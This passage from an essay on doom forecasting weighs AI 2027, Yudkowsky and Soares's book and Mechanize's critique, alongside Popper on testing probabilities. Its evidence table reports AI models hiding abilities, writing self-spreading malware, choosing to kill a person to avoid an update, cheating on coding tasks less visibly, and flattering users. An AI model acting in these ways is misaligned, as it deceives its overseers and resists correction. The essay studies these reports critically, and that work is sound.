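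His argument does identify a difference from the 1970s. Thousands of agronomists were working to prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted, and no one was investing to cause them. Some of the world's richest companies are now trying to make the first half of the AI 2027 scenario happen.

### The scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo had already tried the method once. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that describes the years from 2022 to 2026 one at a time. He aimed to be as realistic as he could, and wrote each year's section assuming his account of the previous years was true.

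*AI 2027* credits the essay with predicting sweeping American controls on chip exports, training runs that cost $100 million, and models that improve by reasoning step by step and by spending more computing power on each answer. These predictions were specific and far from obvious in 2021. *AI 2027* also acknowledges that the essay "got many things wrong". The essay has AI matching human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. It also has AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into hostile territories, but Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as admitting that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

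| | Ehrlich's scenarios | *What 2026 Looks Like* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1968 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Period | To about 1985 | 2022–2026 | 2025–2030 |
| Stated status | Possibilities, not predictions | As realistic as the author could make it | "Our goal is predictive accuracy" |
| Authors' medians | None | 2029 for AGI, which he stated later | 2028 and 2031 for AGI |
| Later checking | Critics compared them with events | His team listed successes and admitted errors | Authors graded 2025 item by item |

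The essay's record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about the next few years of AI. It is weaker evidence than a scored set of forecasts, because he attached no probabilities to the essay's claims and his own team chose which successes to list. The essay also ends in 2026, before the dangerous part, so it cannot show how well he predicts what happens after AI automates its own research. He had meant to continue the story, and Alexander presented *AI 2027* as the promised sequel.

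Unlike Kokotajlo, Ehrlich gave no median for his famines that readers could compare with his scenarios, and in 2009 he defended his record by counting a broader range of deaths than his forecast had. *AI 2027* fixed most of its numbers in advance, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors reported that actual progress was well below the pace they had forecast. They still had to choose which curve and which average to use, but they published those choices.

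### What readers took from it

Press coverage only partly preserved the hedges. The Star's column at the launch called the work a forecast in its headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in its text. In January 2026, after the new model came out, *Inc.* magazine published *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3 that month, and humanity survives for another three years.

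*Inc.* also reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034, which suggested a delay of seven years. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project attributed such errors to two mistakes. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old mode with a figure closer to a median from the new model, and had mistaken the default setting on the model's website, which was Lifland's view, for Kokotajlo's. The team wrote to every publication, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

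The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new mode. Most people will see only the title, which contains a year and no probability. *The Limits to Growth* had the same problem when journalists ignored the warnings beside its graphs.

Even careful critics treated 2027 as the test. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. A dated counter-prediction is fair, although "particularly scary" leaves room for argument. But both scenario authors' median dates for AGI were later than 2027, so they too thought it more likely than not that the year would end without AGI. Suppose Kokotajlo had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then and the critic 2%. If 2027 ended without AGI, that would favour the critic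 by only 0.98 to 0.70, or 1.4 to one.

Greg Colbourn, the PauseAI supporter who has taken bets on the end of the world, thinks the headline year should be even earlier. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that because everyone's life is at stake, the published date should be the one by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that governments should treat it as the deadline for a treaty. He took that date to be 2026. A commenter objected that the forecasts he relied on defined AGI by a few narrow tests, including school mathematics and an old video game, which a harmless system might pass.

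His argument for precaution is sound if the 10% estimate is, since people buy insurance against unlikely events. In a headline, though, the probability becomes a date again, and readers who remember only the year will think the prediction failed if that year passes uneventfully.

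## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a condition and no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a condition in its title instead of a year. The book came out in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

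### What the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares write on page 7 that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In his *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this sentence and accepts the argument, but would add "probably" before "dies". When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking summed up the argument as minds that might kill us, Soares wanted a stronger summary. He said that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

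*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts an event with near certainty if a condition is met, but gives no deadline. Ehrlich's 1968 prologue was just as certain but gave a date. *The Limits to Growth* also said what "will" happen under a condition, but within a hundred years at most. The usual reply to critics, that the old forecasters named dates while AI warnings state probabilities, therefore does not fit this book. Nobody can refute its claim by waiting, and unlike Freitas-Groff's insurance argument, the claim does not rest on a small chance of a very large loss.

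The book also does not forecast that humanity will die, because governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence. To get a p(doom) from the book, a reader must multiply their confidence in its claim by the chance that someone meets the condition. A reader who is 95% sure of the claim and sees a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence this way within ten years gets 9.5%, close to Hubinger's figure. If the same reader puts the chance of building it at 80%, the result is 76%. Two readers who are equally sure of the book's claim can therefore reach p(doom) estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

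The condition's limits are also vague. If a company changed its training methods considerably and built a superintelligence that killed nobody, critics would say the book was wrong, and its defenders could say the new methods were no longer remotely like those of 2025.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares give no date because they count the moment when a technology arrives among the "impossibly hard calls" about the future. They say they do not know "even whether we have ten years left". But they write that predicting what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon can be "an easy call", given enough knowledge and careful reasoning. They later state the principle that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints".

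In the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* cites Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. He warned the American government about atomic weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first test was six years away. The entry also reports that Metaculus users expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Another entry, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, says there is no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, but that it may be a decade away.

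The principle is sound. An amateur cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will win, and the MIT team made a similar point with a ball thrown into the air. We can be confident in those predictions because they rest on thousands of games and well-tested physics. Szilard had evidence too, since experiments in 1939 had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Even so, the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed called it "conceivable", though "much less certain", that powerful bombs would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than Szilard was, although nobody has measured anything comparable about superintelligence. Their comparison supports leaving out the date but gives much less support to the word "will".

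### The charge from Mechanize

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, attacked the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute because, as they say in their first line, critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

They argue that the book's theory should predict something about existing models, because it is about what happens when companies train AI by current methods, and companies have already trained many models that way. They agree that demanding evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable, but say the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do.

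Taken literally, the claim could be proved false. If somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive long afterwards, the book would be wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to avoid building one this way, so if people follow their advice, the claim will never be tested.

The theory rests on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them desires that only roughly served that purpose, and they used birth control once it was available. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training similarly leaves a model with strange drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think this comparison is wrong. Selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains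 AI models, adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is closer to how a child learns, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too.

A forum user who signs as S.K. copied out the essay and answered it passage by passage. S.K. objects to the example of lending on the grounds that people in societies that condemn extramarital sex have it anyway. The objection rests on the difference between what people learn to say and what they learn to do, which is the difference that matters for a chatbot trained to sound friendly.

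### Six lines of evidence

The essay's main example comes from the book's supplement. In the entry *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases, all from 2025, that they say "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts".

| Case | Where it happened | What affects its weight |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4 hid its abilities, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | Tests before release | Anthropic said the released version was roughly in line with other models |
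| Nine of ten models chose to kill a person to avoid an update | A hypothetical scenario at Anthropic | Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the models may only have acted this out |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks | Tests and ordinary use | One user found that it apologised, then cheated less visibly |
| Grok called itself "MechaHitler" | Public use | S.K. quotes an alleged instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
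| ChatGPT flattered users excessively | Public use | It began after an update |
| Chatbots fed users' delusions, some of which ended in suicide | Public use | The users may already have been vulnerable |

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that all six behaviours are "distinctly human". They point out that Hitler was a real person and was wildly antisemitic. They think a "human drives" theory explains every case better, and add that the behaviours are rare. Their argument has some merit, because flattery, cheating and blackmail are familiar human behaviours and models learn from vast amounts of human writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also questions the premise of alien motives, because a model must grasp early in its training what people mean by honesty or harmlessness.

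But Yudkowsky and Soares give a second list in the same entry, which the essay does not discuss. It includes conversations between several models that can turn into gibberish, bad prose by GPT-5 that other models judge delightful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models have shown. These behaviors are much harder to describe as human drives, though also much less alarming than blackmail.

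Human drives in AI systems would not be much comfort anyway. S.K. writes that if AI systems have them, aligning AI could be as hard as keeping the Germans from endorsing Nazism. A reader who commented on a copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* thought that a single superintelligent human would also be a serious danger, simply because that person would have preferences the rest of us do not share. The Mechanize founders' answer is that AIs morally similar to people should be as acceptable as the more intelligent humans whom Yudkowsky and Soares seem happy to see. The six cases cannot settle the separate dispute over whether a human with unlimited power is acceptable.

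The list is weak evidence, though neither side dwells on this, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and a handful of frightening episodes would turn up under almost any theory. It would be more informative to know how often such episodes happen and in which conditions, but neither the supplement's entry nor the essay gives a rate that its theory requires.

### What would count against the theory

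Yudkowsky and Soares write that a kind AI and a strange one would both be helpful in ordinary use, so one has to look at edge cases to tell them apart. They explain in that entry, and in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* and *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, why several kinds of good behaviour should not reassure anyone.

| Observation | How Yudkowsky and Soares read it |
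|---|---|
| An AI says it is friendly | Little evidence, because companies train it to say so |
| AIs help most users most of the time | Consistent with strange drives |
| An AI acts nicely 95% of the time | Does not show that it is 95% nice |
| An experiment suggests that good behaviours go together | Models switch between personas, and what selects the persona is unknown |
| An AI misbehaves under strange or extreme conditions | What the theory predicts |

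The first two readings are reasonable because the rival theory predicts the same thing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that one could say this of anybody. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The analogy leaves out that the company repeatedly selected this colleague for bringing cookies.

The last row implies that if the six cases count in the book's favour, a future model that passed equally harsh tests would have to count against it, because a result can support a theory only if the opposite result would weaken it. Suppose a reader gives the alien-drives theory a 50% chance, and expects serious misbehaviour under pressure with 90% probability if it is true and 60% if it is false. Misbehaviour then raises the theory's chance to 60%, while good behaviour under the same pressure lowers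 it to 20%, a larger change. However, as S.K. notes, a model may recognise a test and behave well for that reason, which would make a clean result weaker evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason for discounting anything found in present models. They argue that engineers must align an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that the solution must work on the first try once it is. The Mechanize founders see no such sharp line. They expect AIs to pass through a middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. They compare this stage to the position of Microsoft, which they say is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily and too weak to take over the world. S.K. answers with the story of *AI 2027*, in which engineers improve one model after another and still lose control. The story shows that this sequence is imaginable, but it is invented, so it is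 not evidence that the sequence is likely.

### The rival theory and its own tests

A defender of the book can reply that if its theory of alien drives is untested, so is the theory that AI will stay manageable. Both predict helpful chatbots for now, so observing helpful chatbots tests neither theory.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats safety as established, but it does not justify the word "will", since two equally untested theories leave a reader uncertain. Barnett and his co-authors would add that history supports them, because cars, planes and electricity all became safer as people found faults and corrected them. The book's defenders reply that none of those technologies could resist correction.

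Another defence is that the argument is a matter of logic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay wrote that the dangerous behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, and that critics dismiss any earlier demonstration as artificial. A logical argument can reach conclusions about systems that nobody has built, but logic alone cannot establish the premise that training leaves strange drives behind, because that is a claim about how neural networks learn.

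S.K. also makes a fallback argument that building a superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. Many people would agree. This is a probabilistic risk claim, and a reader persuaded by it can accept the book's policy without accepting the claim in its title.

### Who committed in advance

The six cases were public before the book came out, so both sides could easily fit a theory to them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily companies would make them act friendly. The complaint is fair, but the three critics cite no earlier forecast of their own that got these things right.

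Yudkowsky did forecast one 2025 result, AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 he put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, put it at about 8%. The supplement mentions only the superforecasters' 2.3%. The outcome favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one, but the forecasts were about AI's ability, and nobody at Mechanize disputes that AI will become very capable.

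S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as seeing "a decent chance" that companies will get chatbot-induced psychosis under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". This is the closest he comes to a commitment about AI behaviour, and it removes a possible test. If chatbots stop feeding delusions, the Mechanize founders can say that trial and error works, and Yudkowsky can say that he expected the patches. A useful test would have both sides state, before a model's release, how often it will cheat or sabotage its instructions in situations it has not met in training.

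### The dates Yudkowsky used to give

Yudkowsky has named dates in the past. AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected Yudkowsky's early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to other thoughtful people who have studied the subject.

| Year | Forecast | Stated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet | "No later than 2010" | Did not happen |
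| 2001 | His own small team's AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Did not happen |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power write an AI that improves itself and transforms the world | None | Open, but AI has needed vast computing power |

Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast resembled a doom warning. Then about 20, he called deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a "virtual certainty" and wanted superintelligence to arrive first. The institute that became MIRI at first set out to build superintelligence. In the 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that such an AI could raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

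Yudkowsky has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, which covers the first two rows of the table. Garfinkel's reading is that Yudkowsky, in his later writing about the mistakes of that period, explores why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI but does not acknowledge mistakes like those in the table. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and thought there was about an even chance he would have to correct something. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. He still thinks old forecasts are the clearest test, since nobody yet knows how the new ones will turn out.

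The record only partly supports the idea that Yudkowsky stopped giving dates because they kept failing. He made the undated claim from the start. In the 1999 essay he wrote that civilisation must end either in superintelligence or in self-destruction, and that "It doesn't matter how long it takes", before adding his best guess that the matter would be settled soon. Once 2010 had passed, the guess was wrong, but the undated claim was unaffected. He has also not given up dates altogether. His bet with Caplan runs to 2030, and his remark about children conceived in 2022 came close to naming a year. Even if missing two dates did persuade him that timing is hard, that was the right conclusion to draw.

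He became more confident in the rest of the forecast. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel describes his estimate as virtually 100% by 2022. Over the same period, many researchers stopped believing in the sudden leap in AI ability that had been a central premise of the early arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depends on that leap. They write that if you tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly. An argument can still hold without one of its premises, but its author should not normally become more certain after losing one unless something else has replaced it.

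Early in his career, he was also wrong about the question that the book calls easy. In 2001 he was trying to build a superintelligence himself, and he later decided that his plans had ignored how hard alignment would be. The book says the question is easy for people with enough background knowledge. He can fairly answer that he lacked that knowledge in 2001, though he thought then that he had it.

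## Whether a probability can be proved wrong, and whether it needs to be

The founders of Mechanize complained that no observation could contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In strict logic, the same is true of any statement that gives an event a chance between 0 and 100%, including the statement that a coin is fair. Popper noticed this in 1934, in the work that proposed falsifiability as the mark of science. He thought it looked fatal to his account, because physicists routinely rely on probabilities and know when to reject one.

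### Popper's rule for improbable results

A fair coin comes up heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Anyone who saw this would suspect the coin, but the run does not contradict the claim that the coin is fair, because a fair coin will eventually produce such runs if people keep tossing it. Popper concluded that no finite number of observations can contradict a probability statement. However strange a run is, someone can always call it a rare stretch of a longer, ordinary sequence.

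Popper also saw how people could abuse this. Given enough time, particles moving at random will fall into any pattern, so someone could "explain" gravity as a coincidence that has lasted for as long as people have observed it. Popper regarded this explanation as worthless to science because it is irrefutable and would work equally well for any other law. Ehrlich's remark that everyone would disappear "unless we are extremely lucky" had the same weakness.

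Popper's solution was a rule, adopted by decision, that scientists should never attribute an effect they can reproduce to a series of accidents. For example, the molecules in a small volume of gas might all gather in one half of it for a moment. A physicist who saw this could not make it happen again or rule out a mistake in the observation. But if it happened every time the physicist repeated the experiment, the rule would require the physicist to reject the probabilities that made it so unlikely.

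The rule needs a standard for "too improbable", and any standard seems arbitrary. Popper answered that with enough trials the choice hardly matters. The table shows the ranges in which a fair coin's share of heads will fall in all but one run in a thousand, or all but one in a million.

| Number of tosses | Range missed once in 1,000 runs | Range missed once in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excludes neither result | Excludes neither result |
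| 100 | 34–66% | 26–74% |
| 10,000 | 48.4–51.6% | 47.6–52.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.84–50.16% | 49.76–50.24% |

With a million tosses, making the standard a thousand times stricter moves each end of the range by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a single toss is too little evidence to give a useful range under any standard.

A 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is like the single toss, because neither extinction, at 10%, nor survival, at 90%, is improbable enough to make anyone reject the figure. If a forecaster had said 99.9%, survival would be a one-in-a-thousand result, and most people would stop listening to that forecaster. Even then, Popper's rule would not strictly apply, because nobody could rerun the decade to find out whether survival was a fluke.

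In 1934 Popper defined probability by frequencies in long sequences. He later came to defend the "propensity" theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as treating probabilities as objective properties of experimental set-ups. On this theory, a die has a one-in-six tendency to show a four even if someone throws it only once, and a 10% chance of extinction could be a fact about the world and not only a measure of someone's belief. But people learn a die's propensity by throwing it, or others like it, many times, and they cannot run repeated trials on a civilisation.

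Defenders of forecasting can reply that a forecaster can be tested repeatedly even if the event can't be repeated. Someone who makes hundreds of 10% forecasts produces the kind of long sequence that Popper's rule requires. If 40% of those events happen, and 40% of the next few hundred given the same probability, the deviation is reproducible and refutes the forecaster's numbers about as well as an experiment refutes a hypothesis in physics. But this tests the forecaster only on questions of that kind, not on extinction.

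### Prediction and prophecy

Popper also attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional scientific predictions, that Y will take place if X does, from unconditional prophecies, that Y will take place. Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse without an "if" because the solar system is isolated, repeats itself and hardly changes, so they know that the conditions of their laws hold. Popper thought that society has none of these properties, so the ability to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that people can predict revolutions.

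He also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions that produced it change. The 2.1% yearly growth of world population around 1970 was a trend, and so is the doubling of METR's time horizons every few months. Popper accepted that trends are useful to know about, but thought a trend needs explaining before anyone can base a prediction on it.

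By this standard Ehrlich's 1968 prologue was a prophecy, because he said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did. *The Limits to Growth* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have the conditional form that Popper approved of, but a conditional prediction also needs evidence to be credible. "If you heat a copper bar, it expands" is credible because people have heated a great many copper bars. No such experiments support the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *The Limits to Growth* used a model in which the MIT team had to guess at some of the relationships.

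Popper's most general argument against prophecy was that discoveries change history and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. New crop varieties, for example, did much to prove Ehrlich's forecast wrong. But people can often foresee that a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be. A car company can plan for cheaper batteries in five years before it knows how to make them. Popper's argument also applies to reassurance, since anyone who says that AI will certainly remain under control is predicting the results of research that nobody has done.

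Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is not a prophet in Popper's sense, because the figure allows for changing conditions and new discoveries. But its author may still have treated a trend as a law, and a reader can find that out only by looking at how the author arrived at the figure.

### The insurance argument

A probability may be useful even if the outcome can never prove it wrong. Freitas-Groff made this point with a comparison to insurance.

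Suppose a burst dam would cost a town $200 million, and engineers put the chance of a burst at 10%. Reinforcing the dam would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 4%. The six-point reduction is worth 6% of $200 million, or $12 million, so the council should pay for the work. There was a 90% chance that the dam would have stood anyway, in which case someone will accuse the council of wasting $5 million on a false alarm, but the decision was still right given what the council knew.

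The calculation depends on how far the work reduces the risk. If nothing could strengthen the dam, a 10% chance of a burst would justify no spending on reinforcement. A risk of only 0.1% would justify spending $100,000 on a valve that removed it, since removing the risk would be worth $200,000. Stated p(doom) figures do not include this reduction, so a government cannot work out from Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% how much any particular law would reduce the danger.

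*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how people in AI safety use probabilities to choose policies. They treat a 10% chance of an outcome with value U as equivalent to a certain outcome worth 0.1 × U, then choose the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI, partly because they distrust the probabilities. They also argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI, and that even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain. For example, confining powerful models to a few companies might keep them away from reckless users, but it might also leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw would endanger them all.

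Uncertainty about whether an action would raise or lower a risk can reverse the advice. Suppose the chance of a burst is still 10%, but reinforcing the dam means drilling into it, and the engineers disagree about the result. They see a 60% chance that the work lowers the risk by six points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by eight. The expected reduction is 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4 points, which is worth $0.8 million, so the council should keep its $5 million.

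This objection counts against particular policies but not the method, which gave the cautious answer once the numbers were right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, such as early warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protections. Choosing policies because they cost little and do good in most circumstances is a rough version of the same calculation. The disagreement is about measures such as licences for building powerful models, which could help in one future and do harm in another.

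A more serious difficulty is that a large enough disaster can make any probability seem important. Multiplying a stated chance of extinction by the world's population of about 8 billion gives an expected number of deaths.

| Chance of human extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' 2022 median for AI by 2100 | About 30 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 |

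If future generations also count, the losses grow without obvious limit. Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinite losses tend to produce absurd conclusions. If policy followed such calculations, anyone could direct it by describing a terrible enough catastrophe and attaching a tiny probability that no one could refute.

One reply is that tiny probabilities with no evidence behind them can support opposite policies. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI research leads to extinction, there may also be a one-in-a-million chance that it produces the only cure for a plague that would have killed everyone. Without evidence for either story, neither should guide policy. Governments do act on small probabilities when they have evidence for them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and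 engineers estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

Some writers would prefer to ignore probabilities below a fixed threshold. Popper's rule sets no threshold and does not need one, because with a million coin tosses the exact threshold hardly matters. In a single decision about extinction it matters enormously, because a government using a threshold of one in a thousand would ignore a risk that it would treat as urgent under a threshold of one in a million. The objection about tiny chances is therefore strong against made-up numbers, but much weaker against Hubinger's 10% or even the superforecasters' 0.38%, which are too large to be negligible. A government needs to know whether there are good grounds for those estimates.

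Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between uncertainty due to missing knowledge and uncertainty due to unpredictable events. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected how imprecisely they had measured its path. More measurements settled the question. But an analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly describing how unpredictable events are, and further observation would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true probability may be zero and research could show that. They include in that category catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions.

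The distinction affects what a government should buy. If 10% is the chance that the dam has a hidden fault, a $500,000 inspection could show whether the fault exists. The council would then pay for the $5 million repair only if inspectors found the fault, which would reduce the average total cost to $1 million. If 10% is the chance of a freak storm, an inspection would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a main goal. That is good advice if the uncertainty can be reduced in time. The astronomers had seven years to track the asteroid, but the most informative evidence about superintelligence may come only from building it.

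### Odds in the Cold War

Some doom warnings gave probabilities long before AI, though defenders of AI warnings sometimes write as if none had. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told *Playboy* in 1963 that the human race might well become extinct before the end of the century because of nuclear war. "Speaking as a mathematician", he said, he put the odds at about three to one against survival.

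In a lecture in December 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

| Warning | Event | Deadline | Stated chance | How far the outcome favours a rival who said 1% |
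|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear bombs go off | 1970 | Certain | Snow was wrong |
| Kennedy, on 1962 | The Soviet Union goes to war | End of the crisis | 33–50% | 1.5 or 2 to one |
| Russell, 1963 | Human extinction | End of the century | 75% | 4 to one |

Bailey lists Russell's odds among "failed prophecies", along with Ehrlich's famines. Humanity's survival is some evidence against Russell, but he had given survival a one-in-four chance, so his forecast did not fail in the way Ehrlich's did.

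A probability can be judged by evidence other than the outcome, as Kennedy's odds in the Cuban missile crisis show. The crisis ended peacefully, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous it was. Thirty years later, former Soviet officers revealed that short-range nuclear warheads had already been in Cuba, where they could have been used against an American invasion. The disclosure made Kennedy's estimate look more reasonable. Researchers can look for similar evidence of how AI might cause a disaster before any disaster occurs.

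Snow argued from probability that if enough countries had enough bombs, accident, folly or madness was certain to set some of them off eventually. The argument is valid for any constant yearly risk above zero, but how soon an explosion becomes likely depends on the size of that risk. At 1% a year, the chance of an explosion would be about 10% after ten years and would not reach 95% for almost 300. A 95% chance within a decade would require a risk of about 26% a year. Snow compared the certain disaster he predicted with the limited risks of an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons, and said that a sane man would not hesitate. If he had put the chance of an explosion at 10%, he would have had to weigh it against the risks of an agreement.

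Russell gave his odds undue authority by speaking as a mathematician, since mathematics has no method for deriving the chance of a nuclear war. Recht thinks that numbers in policy arguments often work like this. He cites Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics and calls quantified risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts "technologies of hubris". These methods seem to offer control over uncertainty, and they turn public decisions into technical ones, which excludes people without the approved expertise. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes. Scientists with a motive to disagree can always ask for more data, each side collects its own uncertainties, and politicians eventually decide without relying on the science.

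Jasanoff is partly right about the dam. A 10% chance of a burst is not enough to decide whether the town should spend its money on the dam or on a school, and an engineer who presents the figure as if it settled the matter is making a decision that belongs to the voters. But giving a number also lets people question it. They can ask why the chance is 10% and not 1%, whereas Snow, by claiming "certainty", asked people to trust his judgement altogether. Robins showed his working, so readers could see that most of the fivefold rise in his estimate came from a change of method.

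The 2022 tournament is a good example of what Sarewitz describes, since four months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer on extinction. But by 2025, the results on its near-term questions had shown that the experts were the better judges of AI progress. Evidence can settle some questions within a political dispute even when it cannot settle the dispute itself.

### When a hedge is an escape

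Landau-Taylor suspects that scrupulous forecasters hedge to avoid embarrassment. Some hedges do serve that purpose, and a few signs help identify them.

A forecaster who names a date, misses it and only then begins to speak of odds may be avoiding another embarrassment, but someone who had learned from the mistake would also become less definite. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a critic of Popper, suggested a way to tell the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit, and calculated where it must be. The Berlin observatory found Neptune there. Popper considered this a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos replied that if the observatory had found nothing, astronomers would have kept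 the theory anyway and blamed the atmosphere or supposed that something was hiding the planet.

Scientists routinely protect their central theories by adjusting other assumptions when a prediction fails, and doing so is not in itself a fault. Lakatos judged these repairs by whether they led to new discoveries. Adams and Leverrier explained Uranus's unexpected orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and their calculations showed astronomers where to look for it. Ehrlich's explanation that the Green Revolution had delayed famine offered nothing new that anyone could check, only famine at a later date. A forecaster who moves from dates to probabilities has a better claim to have learned something if they also lower their confidence or make a new prediction.

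Another sign is a headline that is stronger than the hedged claim beneath it. Readers can test this by putting the qualification into the headline. "AI 2027, or perhaps 2031" would have attracted less attention, and so would Mowshowitz's version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, in which everyone "probably" dies. Some forecasters do the reverse and add a hedged warning of catastrophe to a modest forecast. Bailey quotes the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell, who predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022 and listed among the consequences "possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens". Production figures can show whether he got the date of the peak right, but no evidence could prove the "possibly" wrong.

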